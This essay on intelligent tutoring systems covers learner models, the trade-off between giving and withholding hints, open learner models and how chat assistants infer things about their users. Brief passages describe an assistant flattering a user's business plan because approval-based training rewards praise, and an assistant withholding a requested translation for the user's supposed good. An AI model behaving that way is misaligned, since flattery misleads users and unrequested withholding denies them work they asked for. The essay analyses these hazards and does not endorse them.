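# What intelligent tutoring systems teach about AI that models its users for their own good

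## How tutoring systems model a learner

An intelligent tutoring system is teaching software that follows a learner's work step by step and adapts its help and problems to its model of the learner. Researchers began building such systems in the early 1970s, with the private human tutor as their ideal. One of the first, SCHOLAR, held typed question-and-answer sessions on South American geography. Most of its successors replaced conversation with coached practice, in which students work through problems in algebra, physics, programming or electronics while the software checks their work.

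A learner model is a tutoring system's running estimate of what a learner knows, feels or intends. For decades it mattered mainly to people who built educational software. AI assistants now form similar estimates of their users (called user models when the person is not a student), and their developers generally want them to act for those users' good. Designers of tutoring systems had already faced the problem of deciding when such an estimate justifies helping someone and when it justifies holding back.

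### The four parts

In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997) divided the classic design into a domain model, a learner model, a teaching policy and an interface. Their algebra tutor, which they built at Carnegie Mellon University for Pittsburgh schools, illustrates what each part does.

The domain model holds the knowledge the course teaches. In the algebra tutor, it consists of if-then rules such as "if the goal is to solve for X and the equation has the form aX = b, then divide both sides by a." With enough of these rules, the program can solve each problem itself in many different ways and compare the student's action with those its rules would generate. The rules need to resemble human reasoning. SOPHIE I, an electronics tutor from 1973, evaluated students' measurements by solving sets of equations. It could recommend the best next measurement but could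 not explain why it was best, so students had to work out the reason themselves.

The learner model records how much of the domain model the student has acquired. The simplest version lists the domain model's rules, each with a probability that the student has learned it. Researchers call updating these probabilities knowledge tracing. Early designers also hoped to catalogue each student's misconceptions. Corbett and colleagues recount that this hope faded partly because many errors were improvised patches that a student might not repeat, and partly because an influential 1989 study found that feedback tailored to the misconception worked no better than reteaching the correct method. The typical learner model is therefore modest, and *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, Kurt VanLehn's 2006 guide to the field, calls it "nothing more than a fancy grade book".

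The teaching policy turns the estimate into action, and this is where somebody's view of the learner's good enters the software. Usually it enters as a fixed rule. The first Carnegie Mellon tutors, for instance, made students stay on a recognised solution path at all times, a requirement that Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, describe relaxing in later versions. An experimental system named DT Tutor made the values explicit. For each action a it could take, such as giving a hint or staying silent, it predicted the states s in which the student might end up (having learned, having become frustrated, getting the next step right) and computed an expected utility:

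EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

The tutor then took the action with the highest total. The probabilities P come from data on students, but a designer has to set the utilities U by deciding how much frustration a given amount of learning is worth.

The interface a student works in limits what the software can infer. The algebra tutor has a spreadsheet and a graphing window, so a wrong number in a particular cell shows fairly clearly what the student was attempting. Andes, a college physics tutor, lets students enter equations in any box and any order, so when one is wrong, the software often cannot determine which equation the student had in mind. VanLehn describes this as a general trade-off between how much freedom a system gives students and how well it can diagnose their failures.

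### One wrong step in algebra

VanLehn describes all these systems as running two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and chooses what the student does next. The inner loop runs once per step, such as a line of working, and can mark the step, offer a hint and update the learner model. Older drill software had only the outer loop, so it collected an answer, marked it and moved on.

A student solving 2 + 3x = 20 writes 5x = 20, adding the 2 and the 3 as though the left side were (2 + 3)x. VanLehn uses this error, which is familiar to human tutors, to illustrate how a tutoring system gives help in stages. At first the interface only marks the line as wrong, perhaps by colour, and leaves her to find the mistake. If she asks for help or keeps failing at the same step, she gets a sequence of hints, starting with "You seem to have added 2+3. Is that really appropriate?" The next hint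 points out the grouping she has implied, and the one after that states that multiplication takes precedence over addition. Later hints explain that she needs to isolate x, and that to do so she should subtract 2 from both sides. Only the last hint gives her the line to type, 3x = 20 − 2. The early hints reveal little so that she does most of the thinking.

Meanwhile, the inner loop revises the learner model by inferring a student's skills from each line she types, which is difficult. When a step requires three skills and she gets it wrong, she may lack only one of them, so lowering all three estimates would be unfair to her. Hints make the inference harder, because a student who types the correct line after five of them may have learned the principle or just copied the line. VanLehn lists this among the open design issues.

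When she finishes the problem (x = 6), the outer loop chooses the next one. The tutor has a list of the skills each problem involves, and it compares that list with the learner model. VanLehn gives the example of a problem that uses many skills the student has mastered and just two she has not. She might now get 4 + 5x = 19, where she could make the same mistake. In the Pittsburgh tutor, she would stay in this section of the curriculum until the estimated probability that she knew each rule was close to 1. Other designs leave more of the choice to the student. Andes shows a menu of problems because its users already have homework assignments from their instructors.

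### How well the systems teach

Evaluators usually report results as an effect size, which is the tutored group's average score minus the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). An effect of 0.66 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile of an ordinary class to about the 75th. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tutor, so that the groups do not differ systematically beforehand. A student with hints on screen may solve many problems but learn little, which is why Corbett and colleagues held that evaluation must ultimately measure how well students solve problems on their own. This requires an unassisted test, meaning one taken without the tutor.

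In a 2011 review of experiments, VanLehn found that human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations and intelligent tutoring systems by 0.76. The field had long believed that the figures were 2 and 1. The figure of 2 came from a 1984 article by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, point out that the studies behind it combined tutoring with a special mastery-learning programme, which raised scores by 1.2 standard deviations without any tutor.

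The 0.76 figure somewhat overstates the software's overall effect. It covers only systems that respond to each step. The figure was 0.40 for systems that intervene at a finer grain, and the average over all 54 of VanLehn's comparisons was 0.58. University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a course page on the same review, gives 0.31 for software that responds only to final answers. Following a student's steps therefore seems to help, but finer tracking does not reliably add more.

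Kulik and Fletcher's own meta-analysis pooled the results of 50 controlled evaluations. Tutored students did better in 46 of them, and the median effect size was 0.66. The average effect was 0.73 on tests that the evaluators wrote locally to match what the tutor taught, but only 0.13 on standardised tests. The largest study compared 4,296 students who used an algebra tutor with 5,544 who did not, and found an effect of 0.20 on a standardised test. Kulik and Fletcher attribute the gap between the two kinds of test to the tutors teaching problem solving while multiple-choice exams mostly measured something else. That is plausible, though real but narrow gains would produce the same gap. Only 13 of the 50 studies assigned students to conditions at random, and their average effect was 0.55.

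A smaller group of experiments helps show how much the learner model itself contributes. The comparison students in these experiments read text drawn from the tutor's own materials or watched recordings of other students' sessions, and the tutor's median advantage shrank to 0.24. Some of the benefit appears to come from good explanations that would help anybody.

### User models that nobody designed

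A chat assistant has no list of a user's skills and no rule for updating one, yet its replies vary with who seems to be asking. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next. Messages like "my supervisor says the stats are wrong and I defend on Friday" tend to come from graduate students who are short of time. A system that predicts text well has to be sensitive to such cues, so the reply may well be brisk and reassuring, and assume some knowledge of statistics. No programmer wrote a rule for this inference, which is held in unlabeled numbers inside the network while it produces the reply.

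Memory is a second source of information about the user. Many assistants keep notes between conversations (for example, that the user is writing a thesis on soil chemistry or prefers short answers) or retrieve passages from old ones, and the software gives these to the language model along with the new message. The notes come closest to a tutor's learner model, since they persist and the user can often read and delete them. But unlike a tutor's estimates, they aren't routinely revised after every answer, so an outdated note can still affect replies months later.

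The rest comes from training, before the person types anything. The network learns from its original training text which ways of writing go with which kinds of people. Developers then commonly adjust it using human judgements of its replies, and from these it picks up general expectations about how long an answer people want and how much disagreement they will tolerate. The assistant applies these expectations, which amount to a model of the typical rater, to every user.

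Products sold as tutors often work the same way. Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* that many current chat tutors rely on a language model's default behaviour plus well-written prompts, and that their builders have largely ignored the lessons of earlier tutoring systems. Vanacore and colleagues want designers to bring back knowledge tracing and affect detection, which infers states such as boredom or frustration.

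The older kind of model is narrow and can be wrong, but researchers can catch its errors. If it gives a student a 90 per cent chance of getting the next step right, the student's next step is evidence for or against that estimate. An assistant's impression that somebody is anxious, or a beginner, is seldom tested this way. A chat box is also about as free as an interface can be, which puts it at the bad end of VanLehn's trade-off, because people can say anything and any one message supports many readings.

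The bigger difference is purpose. In a tutoring system, a step is incorrect only relative to instructional objectives, which VanLehn thought course instructors should help to set. A general assistant has no such objectives, so its standard for what is good for the user has to come from elsewhere, such as the request itself, the developer's written guidelines or the ratings used in training.

### Three hazards

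Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice, without their agreement, for their own good. Suppose a man asks an assistant to translate a letter to his landlord. Because a stored note shows that he is studying German, the assistant gives him vocabulary hints and encourages him to try it himself, though he wanted a translation. Tutoring systems are designed to do something similar. VanLehn reports it as common wisdom that a system should refuse a hint, even on request, when the student could work out the step by thinking hard enough. Unlike the man, a student who signed up for an algebra course has arguably agreed to this.

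Over-reliance is using help in a way that leaves a person less able or less willing to do work they want to be able to do alone. For example, a new employee who hopes to become a confident writer might let an assistant draft every email, and six months later dread writing one unaided. An employee who has no wish to write well and gets good emails the same way is not over-relying, because they have lost nothing they cared about. Over-reliance is therefore hard to guard against, because the assistant would need to know the person's aims as well as their skills, and if it guessed wrong, its safeguards would be paternalistic.

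The remaining hazard comes from how developers train these systems. Approval (a thumbs-up, a high rating, reported satisfaction) is easy to collect, while benefit may take months to show. Developers can therefore use approval as a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the real goal. Suppose a woman shows an assistant her plan for a café and asks what it thinks. Warm praise earns a thumbs-up. A warning that the rent is too high for the café to survive might not, though it could save her a good deal of money. Training on approval makes highly rated replies more likely, even when a different reply would help the user more. One result is sycophancy, which means putting agreement, flattery or a user's feelings ahead of accuracy or useful criticism. A tutor that advances students on their estimated mastery is less exposed to this problem, because flattering students does not help them solve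 problems correctly.

People who take these hazards seriously still disagree about what to do. Some would let the tutor decide when to help, because they think learners are poor judges of what helps them learn. Others would leave the decision to learners and their teachers. Still others put enjoyment first, because learners can't learn from a tutor they don't use. Much of the disagreement is about facts. Can a system tell what a learner knows, feels and wants? Do learners ask for help when it is good for them, and does getting it leave them less able to work alone? Does their approval show that a tutor helped, and if not, what should developers train a tutor to maximise? Another question is how far any answers from the classroom apply to assistants that were never meant to teach.

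## The case for letting the tutor decide when to help

Help is system-regulated when the software decides its timing and amount, and on-demand when the learner can request it at any moment. The case for system-regulated help starts from the fact that help with tonight's homework can leave a student less ready for next month's exam. She feels the benefit at once and the harm much later, so her own sense of what is working is a poor guide. A tutor with a record of her answers, and of how other students fared after the same hint, could choose better than she does. People who hold this view expect most students in her position to misjudge, not just lazy ones. Trials have begun to test the idea directly. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes one in which chess students gained 64 per cent when software controlled the tips and 30 per cent when they could ask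 for them. But most of the case comes from older research on how people learn.

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on the Carnegie Mellon tutors, gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of when giving help serves learning better than withholding it. According to *Assistance dilemma*, a reference page from the Pittsburgh research centre LearnLab, help gives students information they would not have produced for themselves, but it may make them less engaged or keep lasting memories from forming. Withholding help makes them build the knowledge themselves, but may leave them "floundering, frustrated and wasting time".

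Both risks arise when the algebra student writes 5x = 20. If the tutor immediately tells her to subtract 2 from both sides, she will have a correct line within seconds but may make the same mistake on the next problem. If it stays silent, she may find the error herself, or she may spend ten minutes doubting steps she had right.

LearnLab's *Assistance* measures help by how much it raises a student's chance of getting the steps right during training. A worked example, a problem printed with its full solution, therefore gives more assistance than the same problem without the solution. This definition separates assistance from learning, so researchers can ask how much assistance produces the most learning.

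Koedinger and Aleven reviewed experiments on the Carnegie Mellon tutors and found only partial answers, so they called the balance between giving and withholding help an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that help varies in many ways. A designer can change the gap between practice sessions, the mix of examples and problems, or the delay before feedback, and finding the best setting for one does little to identify the best setting for the others. The best settings also depend on what the student already knows. Educators have long argued over whether to explain more or let students discover more, and LearnLab's position is that neither side will turn out to be right in general. Researchers have to estimate the best level of help for a given goal and a given state of knowledge. If that is correct, no fixed rule will suit every student, and whoever sets the level of help needs to know what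 the student currently understands.

### Why withholding help can work

Some ways of making study harder slow a learner's visible progress but improve what she remembers later. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, explain this by giving every memory two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now. Studying or recalling an item raises both, but storage strength rises less when retrieval strength is already high. Rereading a formula after a minute therefore adds little storage strength, while recalling it a week later, when it is harder to remember, adds much more. By the same reasoning, a hint that shows a student the formula removes the effort of recalling it, which would have strengthened her memory.

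Performance during practice is therefore a misleading measure of learning. Bjork and Bjork warn that learners and teachers who trust it can come to prefer the worse way of studying. They also admit they once believed, "somewhat naively", that showing people the benefits of difficulty would be enough to make them adopt it. Supporters of system-regulated help can take this as a reason to build the difficulty into the software, because explaining its benefits to students has not been enough.

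Manu Kapur goes further in his research on productive failure by having students attempt problems they will almost certainly get wrong. In *Productive Failure*, Kapur and Roll (2023) describe an experiment with 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore who had not yet studied standard deviation. Some worked in groups for forty minutes to devise a formula for identifying the most consistent of three football strikers from twenty years of goal counts. All three players averaged 14 goals a year and ranged from 9 to 19, so the mean and range could not separate them. Each group produced about six solutions, but none found the standard one. Their teacher then compared their attempts and taught the correct method. In the other classes, the same teacher explained the method first and set the striker problem afterwards. On a test the next day, the students who had tried the problem first did better on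 conceptual questions and on an unfamiliar topic, and no worse at calculating.

Kapur assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between classes could account for some of that result. In a meta-analysis that Kapur co-wrote, covering 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants, the advantage in understanding and transfer was 0.36 standard deviations, and 0.58 where teachers followed the design most closely. Kapur and Roll acknowledge that the method does not improve routine calculation and works better from secondary school onwards, and they recommend it for only three to five central ideas a semester. Because the students in these studies always got the explanation in the end, the evidence supports a tutor that delays help but not one that refuses it.

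Struggle is useless when the learner doesn't know enough to make progress. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the range of tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. On easier tasks she is practising what she already knows, and on harder ones even good help fails. Bjork and Bjork similarly say that a difficulty becomes undesirable if the learner lacks the background to respond to it.

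Many novices learn better when they are first shown how to solve a problem. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, published in 2023, pooled 55 studies and found that worked examples raised performance by an average of 0.48 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that a beginner who is searching for any way to reach the answer has little attention left for learning the method. Kapur's striker problem avoids this by keeping the arithmetic simple and letting students start from intuition.

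These results suggest a simple policy of showing beginners how to solve problems and then gradually withdrawing help, but the evidence for tailoring that policy to each student is less clear. In *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014) compared four kinds of examples and problems. Worked examples took the least time and mental effort, and, to the researchers' surprise, students with high and low prior knowledge did not benefit differently. If that held generally, a tutor would gain little by estimating each student's knowledge before choosing between an example and a problem.

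### The assistance formula

Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, express the trade-off as a ratio:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

P is the chance that the student succeeds at a step. Sb and Fb are the benefits to learning of success and failure, and Sc and Fc are their costs, which are easiest to think of as minutes. L is the student's expected learning per minute. More help raises P but usually lowers Sb, because the student learns less from a success with help than from one without.

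An invented example shows how the best choice changes as a student learns. A success is worth 10 points of learning if she works alone, 7 if she has had a hint and 4 if she is following a worked example. A failure is worth 1 point. Successes take two minutes and failures five. For a student halfway through the topic who succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a hint, L is (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5) = 5.8 / 2.6 ≈ 2.23. The table gives the chance of success and L for three stages of learning.

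| Student | Works alone | Gets a hint | Follows a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10%, L = 0.40 | 30%, L = 0.68 | 90%, **L = 1.61** |
| Halfway | 40%, L = 1.21 | 80%, **L = 2.23** | 100%, L = 2.00 |
| Near mastery | 90%, **L = 3.96** | 100%, L = 3.50 | 100%, L = 2.00 |

Beginners learn fastest from a worked example, students halfway through from a hint, and students near mastery from working without help. For the students halfway through, learning rises and then falls as help increases, the inverted U that Pavlik and Koedinger regard as characteristic of the dilemma.

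The formula also reconciles the findings on difficulty. Desirable difficulties increase Sb for unaided success. Productive failure depends on a large Fb, which is possible if a good explanation follows. Worked examples suit novices because novices have a low P and their failures take a long time.

Measuring these quantities has proved harder than writing them down. Pavlik and Koedinger had a working model for the spacing of practice, but their models for other kinds of help were still in progress. Large platforms now allow a more direct approach. Schmucker (2025) used data from one million students to estimate the effects of more than 43,000 individual hints and other pieces of assistance, and trained a policy to choose among them for each question. No single type of assistance was best. This is probably the strongest practical argument for letting the software choose, because a student who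 meets a question once can't know which hint has worked for other people.

### When the easy option is a temptation

So far the learner has been mistaken about what helps her. An economic argument supports restricting help even when she fully understands the consequences.

In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher who repeatedly chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger, later reward. While she is unskilled, an AI agent makes her more likely to succeed at either, but she becomes skilled only by working without it. If she has no self-control problem, access to AI cannot lower the expected value of her choices over time, because she will use it only when that is worthwhile and loses nothing by leaving it alone.

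The result changes if passing up an immediate reward takes effort. Fudenberg and Levine set the disutility of that effort at α(τ − r)², where τ is the best immediate payoff available, r is the immediate payoff of what she chooses, and α measures how severe her self-control problem is. AI raises τ, so she has more to resist, and the effort of resisting leaves her worse off even if she never opens the program.

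Suppose she has a 0.5 chance of success alone and 0.9 with AI, a successful short project is worth 1, a successful long one is worth 1.5 in today's terms, and α is 0.6. Without AI, the long project is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5², or 0.60, and the short one 0.50, so she chooses the long one. Access to AI raises τ from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers the value of doing the long project alone to 0.26 and the short one to 0.40. If she is patient enough, she still declines the AI because she wants the skill, but she switches to the short project. Fudenberg and Levine call this reversal. It depends on the squared term, which makes each further bit of temptation harder to resist than the last, and it disappears if the difficulty rises linearly.

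Less patient researchers do use the AI. Some have it carry out the long project and learn nothing, while others abandon the long project for an AI-assisted short one. In a stranger case in the model, AI leads someone to acquire skill she would otherwise have done without, because it makes remaining unskilled less attractive. She ends up more capable but worse off, which a tutor that measured only skill would record as a success.

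Fudenberg and Levine conclude that there is a role for training rules and staged access, in which people get the AI once they have the skill. Their model shows how such harm could arise but does not estimate how often. It includes only one kind of AI, which does the work with minimal human input, and they acknowledge that it cannot represent a well-structured AI tutor that improves exam results.

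### Restriction as a commitment

A researcher who foresaw all this might ask someone to keep the AI off her computer until she had learned the work, much as a person who struggles to save might choose an account that penalises early withdrawals. Economists call this a commitment device. Fudenberg and Levine do not discuss consent, but their model suggests a reply to the charge of paternalism. A tutor that refuses a hint overrides what the student wants at that moment to carry out what she wanted when she enrolled. If she agreed to the refusals beforehand, they are not paternalistic. She could not get the same benefit by resolving to ignore the hint button, because in the model having the button available makes her worse off even when she doesn't press it.

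A little evidence suggests that learners would accept such terms. Glessmer (2026) reports that when researchers asked the chess students with on-demand tips how they would like to train in future, 40 per cent chose "no tips", the most popular option. The question was hypothetical, though, and most students chose something else. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes a learning platform that let people begin studying only in time windows they had booked. Its designers call this "deliberately paternalistic", and argue that it was tolerable because learners picked their own windows, renewed the commitment daily and could study whatever they liked once inside. They leave open how the scheme affects motivation beyond 25 days. A tutor that withholds hints intrudes further, because it controls what happens during the work.

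The people who most need a commitment may also be the least likely to choose one. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a study of loan repayment, cites evidence that demand for commitment is lowest among people with the most time-inconsistent preferences, who plan one thing and then do another. If a tutor offers restricted help as an option, these students will tend to decline it, and if the tutor restricts them anyway, it can no longer justify doing so by their agreement. The paper also describes David Laibson's theory that organisations may conceal commitment features that people need but do not ask for. A tutor that gave weaker hints without telling its students would fit that description, and they would not have agreed to the restriction.

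A similar difficulty arises with a student who wrongly believes that hints are teaching her, because she has no reason to sign up for fewer of them. The economists' guarantee that access does no harm doesn't apply to her either, because it holds only if she knows what she will lose by using the help. Restricting her hints is therefore justified only if the tutor is right.

### What the tutor has to get right

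In the invented example, a tutor that mistakes the beginner for a student near mastery and leaves her to work alone cuts her learning per minute from 1.61 to 0.40. Giving the student near mastery an unnecessary hint lowers that student's rate much less, from 3.96 to 3.50. The size of these losses depends on the numbers chosen, but students are better off deciding for themselves unless the tutor's errors reduce their learning less than their own errors would.

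Current AI tutors have not clearly met this condition. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which treats tutoring as a training problem for language models, notes that the tutor knows the content but not the student's state, and that everything it does must help uncover that state while also changing it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) points out that researchers usually rate chat tutors one reply at a time. Such ratings can show that a tutor withheld the answer, but not whether it gave more help after a student had failed three times. Good human tutors do this, but it is not yet known whether AI tutors with rules against revealing answers do. The argument for expert judgement gives little support to a tutor that withholds answers from everyone, because that tutor is applying a fixed rule.

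Restricting when students can use a tutor can also be worse than not restricting it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone, an AI tutor available only after they had read by themselves, or the same tutor without restriction. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to wait. A supporter of system-regulated help can fairly reply that this restriction was the same for everyone and so involved no judgement about any particular student, but it was still a form of staged access.

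The argument also holds only if the learner wants to learn. Every benefit in the assistance formula is a gain in learning, so the formula gives no reason to withhold an answer from someone who wants only the answer, as many users of general assistants do. Enrolling in a course is some evidence of wanting to learn, but it isn't conclusive. A student who takes algebra only because her degree requires it may just want to pass. Unlike the researcher in Fudenberg and Levine's model, she may have no long-term plan to become skilled, and so no such plan that a restriction could protect.

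## The case for leaving the decision with learners and teachers

People who would leave decisions about help to learners think that a tutor can know how to teach a student without knowing what she should want. Even if a tutoring system can predict which hint would teach her the most, it cannot determine from her answers whether she should spend an evening on more algebra instead of history, because that depends on her plans and what she cares about.

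Those who would leave the decision with learners and teachers also object to models that learners cannot see. An estimate of what a student knows may be wrong for a reason she could easily explain. Her brother may have typed the last three answers, or she may have learned the method from a video at the weekend. If she can't see the estimate, she can't correct it, and she may never find out why she keeps getting easy problems. Hiding the model also weakens the argument that restrictions are justified because the student agreed to them in advance. Accepting limits on hints when she enrolled did not mean accepting whatever the software would later conclude about her.

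Making choices also takes practice. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill compared judgement to a muscle that strengthens only with use. A student whose software has always chosen her problems and timed her hints has had little practice at noticing that she is stuck or deciding what to study next, and she will have to do both when the course ends. Mill exempted children from his argument, and many tutoring systems teach children. But children have to start making some choices before they can make them well, and a poor choice of which equation to try next does little harm.

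### Letting learners see the model

The main practical proposal is the open learner model, which learners can see and sometimes question or change. Judy Kay, a computer scientist who has worked on the idea since the 1990s, wanted user models to be "scrutable", meaning that people could examine what a system had concluded about them and why. *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* (Bull, 2016) lists aims that include giving learners access to the data a system holds about them, letting them correct it, and helping them reflect more on what they know, plan their study better and trust the software more.

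The most common display is a set of skill meters, bars that lengthen as the estimated mastery of each skill rises. Some systems also show their evidence. Next-TELL lists each piece of evidence with its weight and its origin (a teacher, a student, a classmate or an automated test). Another system highlighted passages it had added to or left out of a text because of the reader's estimated level, so that readers could judge whether the estimate was right.

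Control over the model distinguishes open learner models from the dashboards that many schools use to track students. Bodily, Kay and colleagues reviewed research on both and found that 81 per cent of papers on open learner models described an interactive system, compared with 31 per cent of papers on dashboards.

Designers differ on how much control to give learners over the software's model of them, and the designs differ most when the learner and the software cannot agree. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) uses "scrutable" more narrowly than Kay, for models that learners can view but not change. Learners can change an editable model at will. With a persuadable model, they have to convince the software, usually by answering more questions. With a negotiated model, the learner and the software try to agree on an estimate.

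| System | What the learner can do | Whose view prevails in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| TARDIS (job interviews) | View the estimates | The software's |
| Editable models | Change any estimate directly | The learner's |
| EER-Tutor (database design) | Challenge an estimate, then answer test questions | The software's, after it marks the answers |
| xOLM (mathematics) | Dispute the estimate or the evidence for it | The learner's |
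| Mr Collins (language learning) | Argue using the same moves as the software | Neither; the software keeps both |
| EI-OSM (school assessment) | Add evidence and dispute claims | The teacher's |

Susan Bull and Helen Pain built the tutoring program Mr Collins in 1995. For each type of sentence it teaches, the program records its estimate of the student's understanding and the student's confidence in her own knowledge, and shows her both figures in a table. If they differ, either she or the program can start a discussion, in which both can challenge a figure, offer evidence, request an explanation, agree, disagree or suggest a compromise. The student picks her moves from menus. For example, she can choose to justify herself and then select "I have forgotten" as her evidence, which only she could know. In a study with nine students, they challenged figures they disagreed with, and most liked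 having the program challenge their changes in return.

A later system, STyLE-OLM, shows how such a discussion can turn into teaching. In one example, a student of finance terms states that the capital market deals in short-term investments. When the program requests a reason, he answers that the capital market deals in treasury bills, which are short-term. He then checks both parts of this answer. Treasury bills are short-term, but nothing in the program's knowledge of finance supports the idea that the capital market deals in them, so he withdraws his claim. The program had noted a possible misconception but leaves it out of the final model because the discussion has not confirmed it. Marking his first statement wrong and moving on would have given the program less information about him and taught him less about treasury bills.

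### Whether seeing the model helps

Children seem able to use these systems sensibly. CALMsystem showed 25 pupils aged ten and eleven its estimates of their knowledge, using faces that varied in cheerfulness. Some pupils could only look at their model, while others could also dispute it by typing questions to a chatbot, such as "why do we think differently?" Both groups became more accurate at assessing their own knowledge, and Bull reports that the pupils who could dispute their model improved significantly more.

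Open models may also raise test scores, but this is less certain. In *Supporting Students' Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model*, Long and Aleven (2013) reported what they believed was the first experiment to find such an effect. They randomly assigned 62 seventh-grade students in Pittsburgh to use one of four versions of an equation tutor for five class periods. In two versions, a student who finished a problem first rated how well she could solve equations of that level, said whether she had mastered it, and named her weakest skill. Her skill bars appeared only after that and moved to their new positions, so she could compare her judgement with the tutor's. The researchers also varied whether students could choose the level of their next problem.

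Among the 56 students who completed the tutor, those with the open model scored higher on the unassisted test. The difference was clearest on true-or-false questions about concepts, where they averaged about 53 per cent and the others 41 per cent. They had also been ahead on those questions before the experiment, by 48 to 41 per cent, a gap that was not statistically significant but was about half the size of the later one. Neither the open model nor choosing the level made a significant difference to scores on solving equations.

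The open model did not make students better judges of their own ability either, although Long and Aleven had predicted that it would. Students with the open model also answered reflection questions that the others never saw, so the benefit may have come from stopping to think about each problem. A tutor could encourage students to do that without showing them the model.

A second, larger experiment did not reproduce the overall benefit. Students who saw their model learned more about solving equations than those who did not, but only when they also shared control over which problems came next. This makes sense, because information about your weaknesses is more useful if you can act on it. But the finding was unexpected and the study's main predictions had failed, so the result needs to be replicated.

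Other evidence is harder to interpret. Long and Aleven had earlier interviewed high-school students who had used the Carnegie Mellon tutor for at least three years. The students watched their skill bars closely and were encouraged when they changed, but their own view of their skills differed markedly from the tutor's estimates. *Supporting knowledge monitoring ability* reports that university students on programming and database courses became better at assessing their knowledge over a semester. But both groups it compares had an open model, so ordinary practice might explain the improvement.

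The case for open learner models is modest if learning is the only measure, but much of the argument for them doesn't depend on test scores. If students are entitled to contest judgements that shape their education, they should be able to see those judgements even if their marks stay the same.

### Opening an assistant's model of its user

A chat assistant's model of its user is harder to show than a tutoring system's, because it is spread across a neural network instead of stored in a list. In 2024, researchers built a prototype dashboard for LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, an open-source chat model, that showed users the model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status and let users change those estimates. The researchers obtained the estimates with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a trait from the network's internal numbers.

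The methods have since improved, and researchers have found some of their limits. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes decoders trained to recover an assistant's impressions of a user from its internal activity. The decoders outperformed direct questioning, so a user who asked an assistant what it had inferred about her would get a less reliable answer than a decoder would give. The paper's example of possible harm is an assistant that infers that someone is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears.

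In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for reading and editing a model's impressions of its user, and tested it on three small open models. In one example, changing a user's inferred income from middle to low shifted the travel recommendations towards cheaper options. They also tested older probes, which learn from conversations containing explicit cues about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or more on similar conversations but only about 0.4 on natural ones. A dashboard that relied on them would often misreport the model's impression of the user.

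Editing also has side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits changed the model's answers about the intended trait 78 per cent of the time, but also changed those about other traits 37 per cent of the time. A woman who corrected her age might unknowingly change what the assistant assumed about her education. Moving a skill bar in an equation tutor is much less likely to do this, because the designer decides which estimates depend on which.

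Ordinary users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can now view what it has stored in memory topic by topic and edit or delete any of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude does not store subjects such as health, religion or political beliefs unless the user turns that on. Memory itself is on by default for individual subscribers and free users, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains.

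ChatGPT is less open about what it remembers. It keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, but it also draws on details from past chats, which change as the software updates what it treats as useful. Users can read a summary, but OpenAI warns that it may not include everything ChatGPT's memory can use.

Even a complete list of an assistant's memories would leave out much of what it infers about a user. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which stores facts from what a user has written, from inference, which draws conclusions she never stated. If a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the assistant might store a note that she was ill. It could also infer her position at work and how she gets on with her manager, and use both to draft the email without saving either conclusion anywhere she could see it.

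To find out how people react to such inferences, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that generated them from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. Because the inferences came from the tool, the study cannot show what ChatGPT itself had inferred. The participants rated 215 of the inferences and judged 77 per cent accurate. They were generally more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another complained that the tool had presented a single request as a habit.

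The participants wanted to correct errors like these. But they also thought that 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to have, and some didn't mind an inference existing as long as other companies could not use it. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when an outside application acted on it. Open learner models were designed mainly to settle whether an estimate is right, but an assistant's users also need a way to say that a correct estimate should be private.

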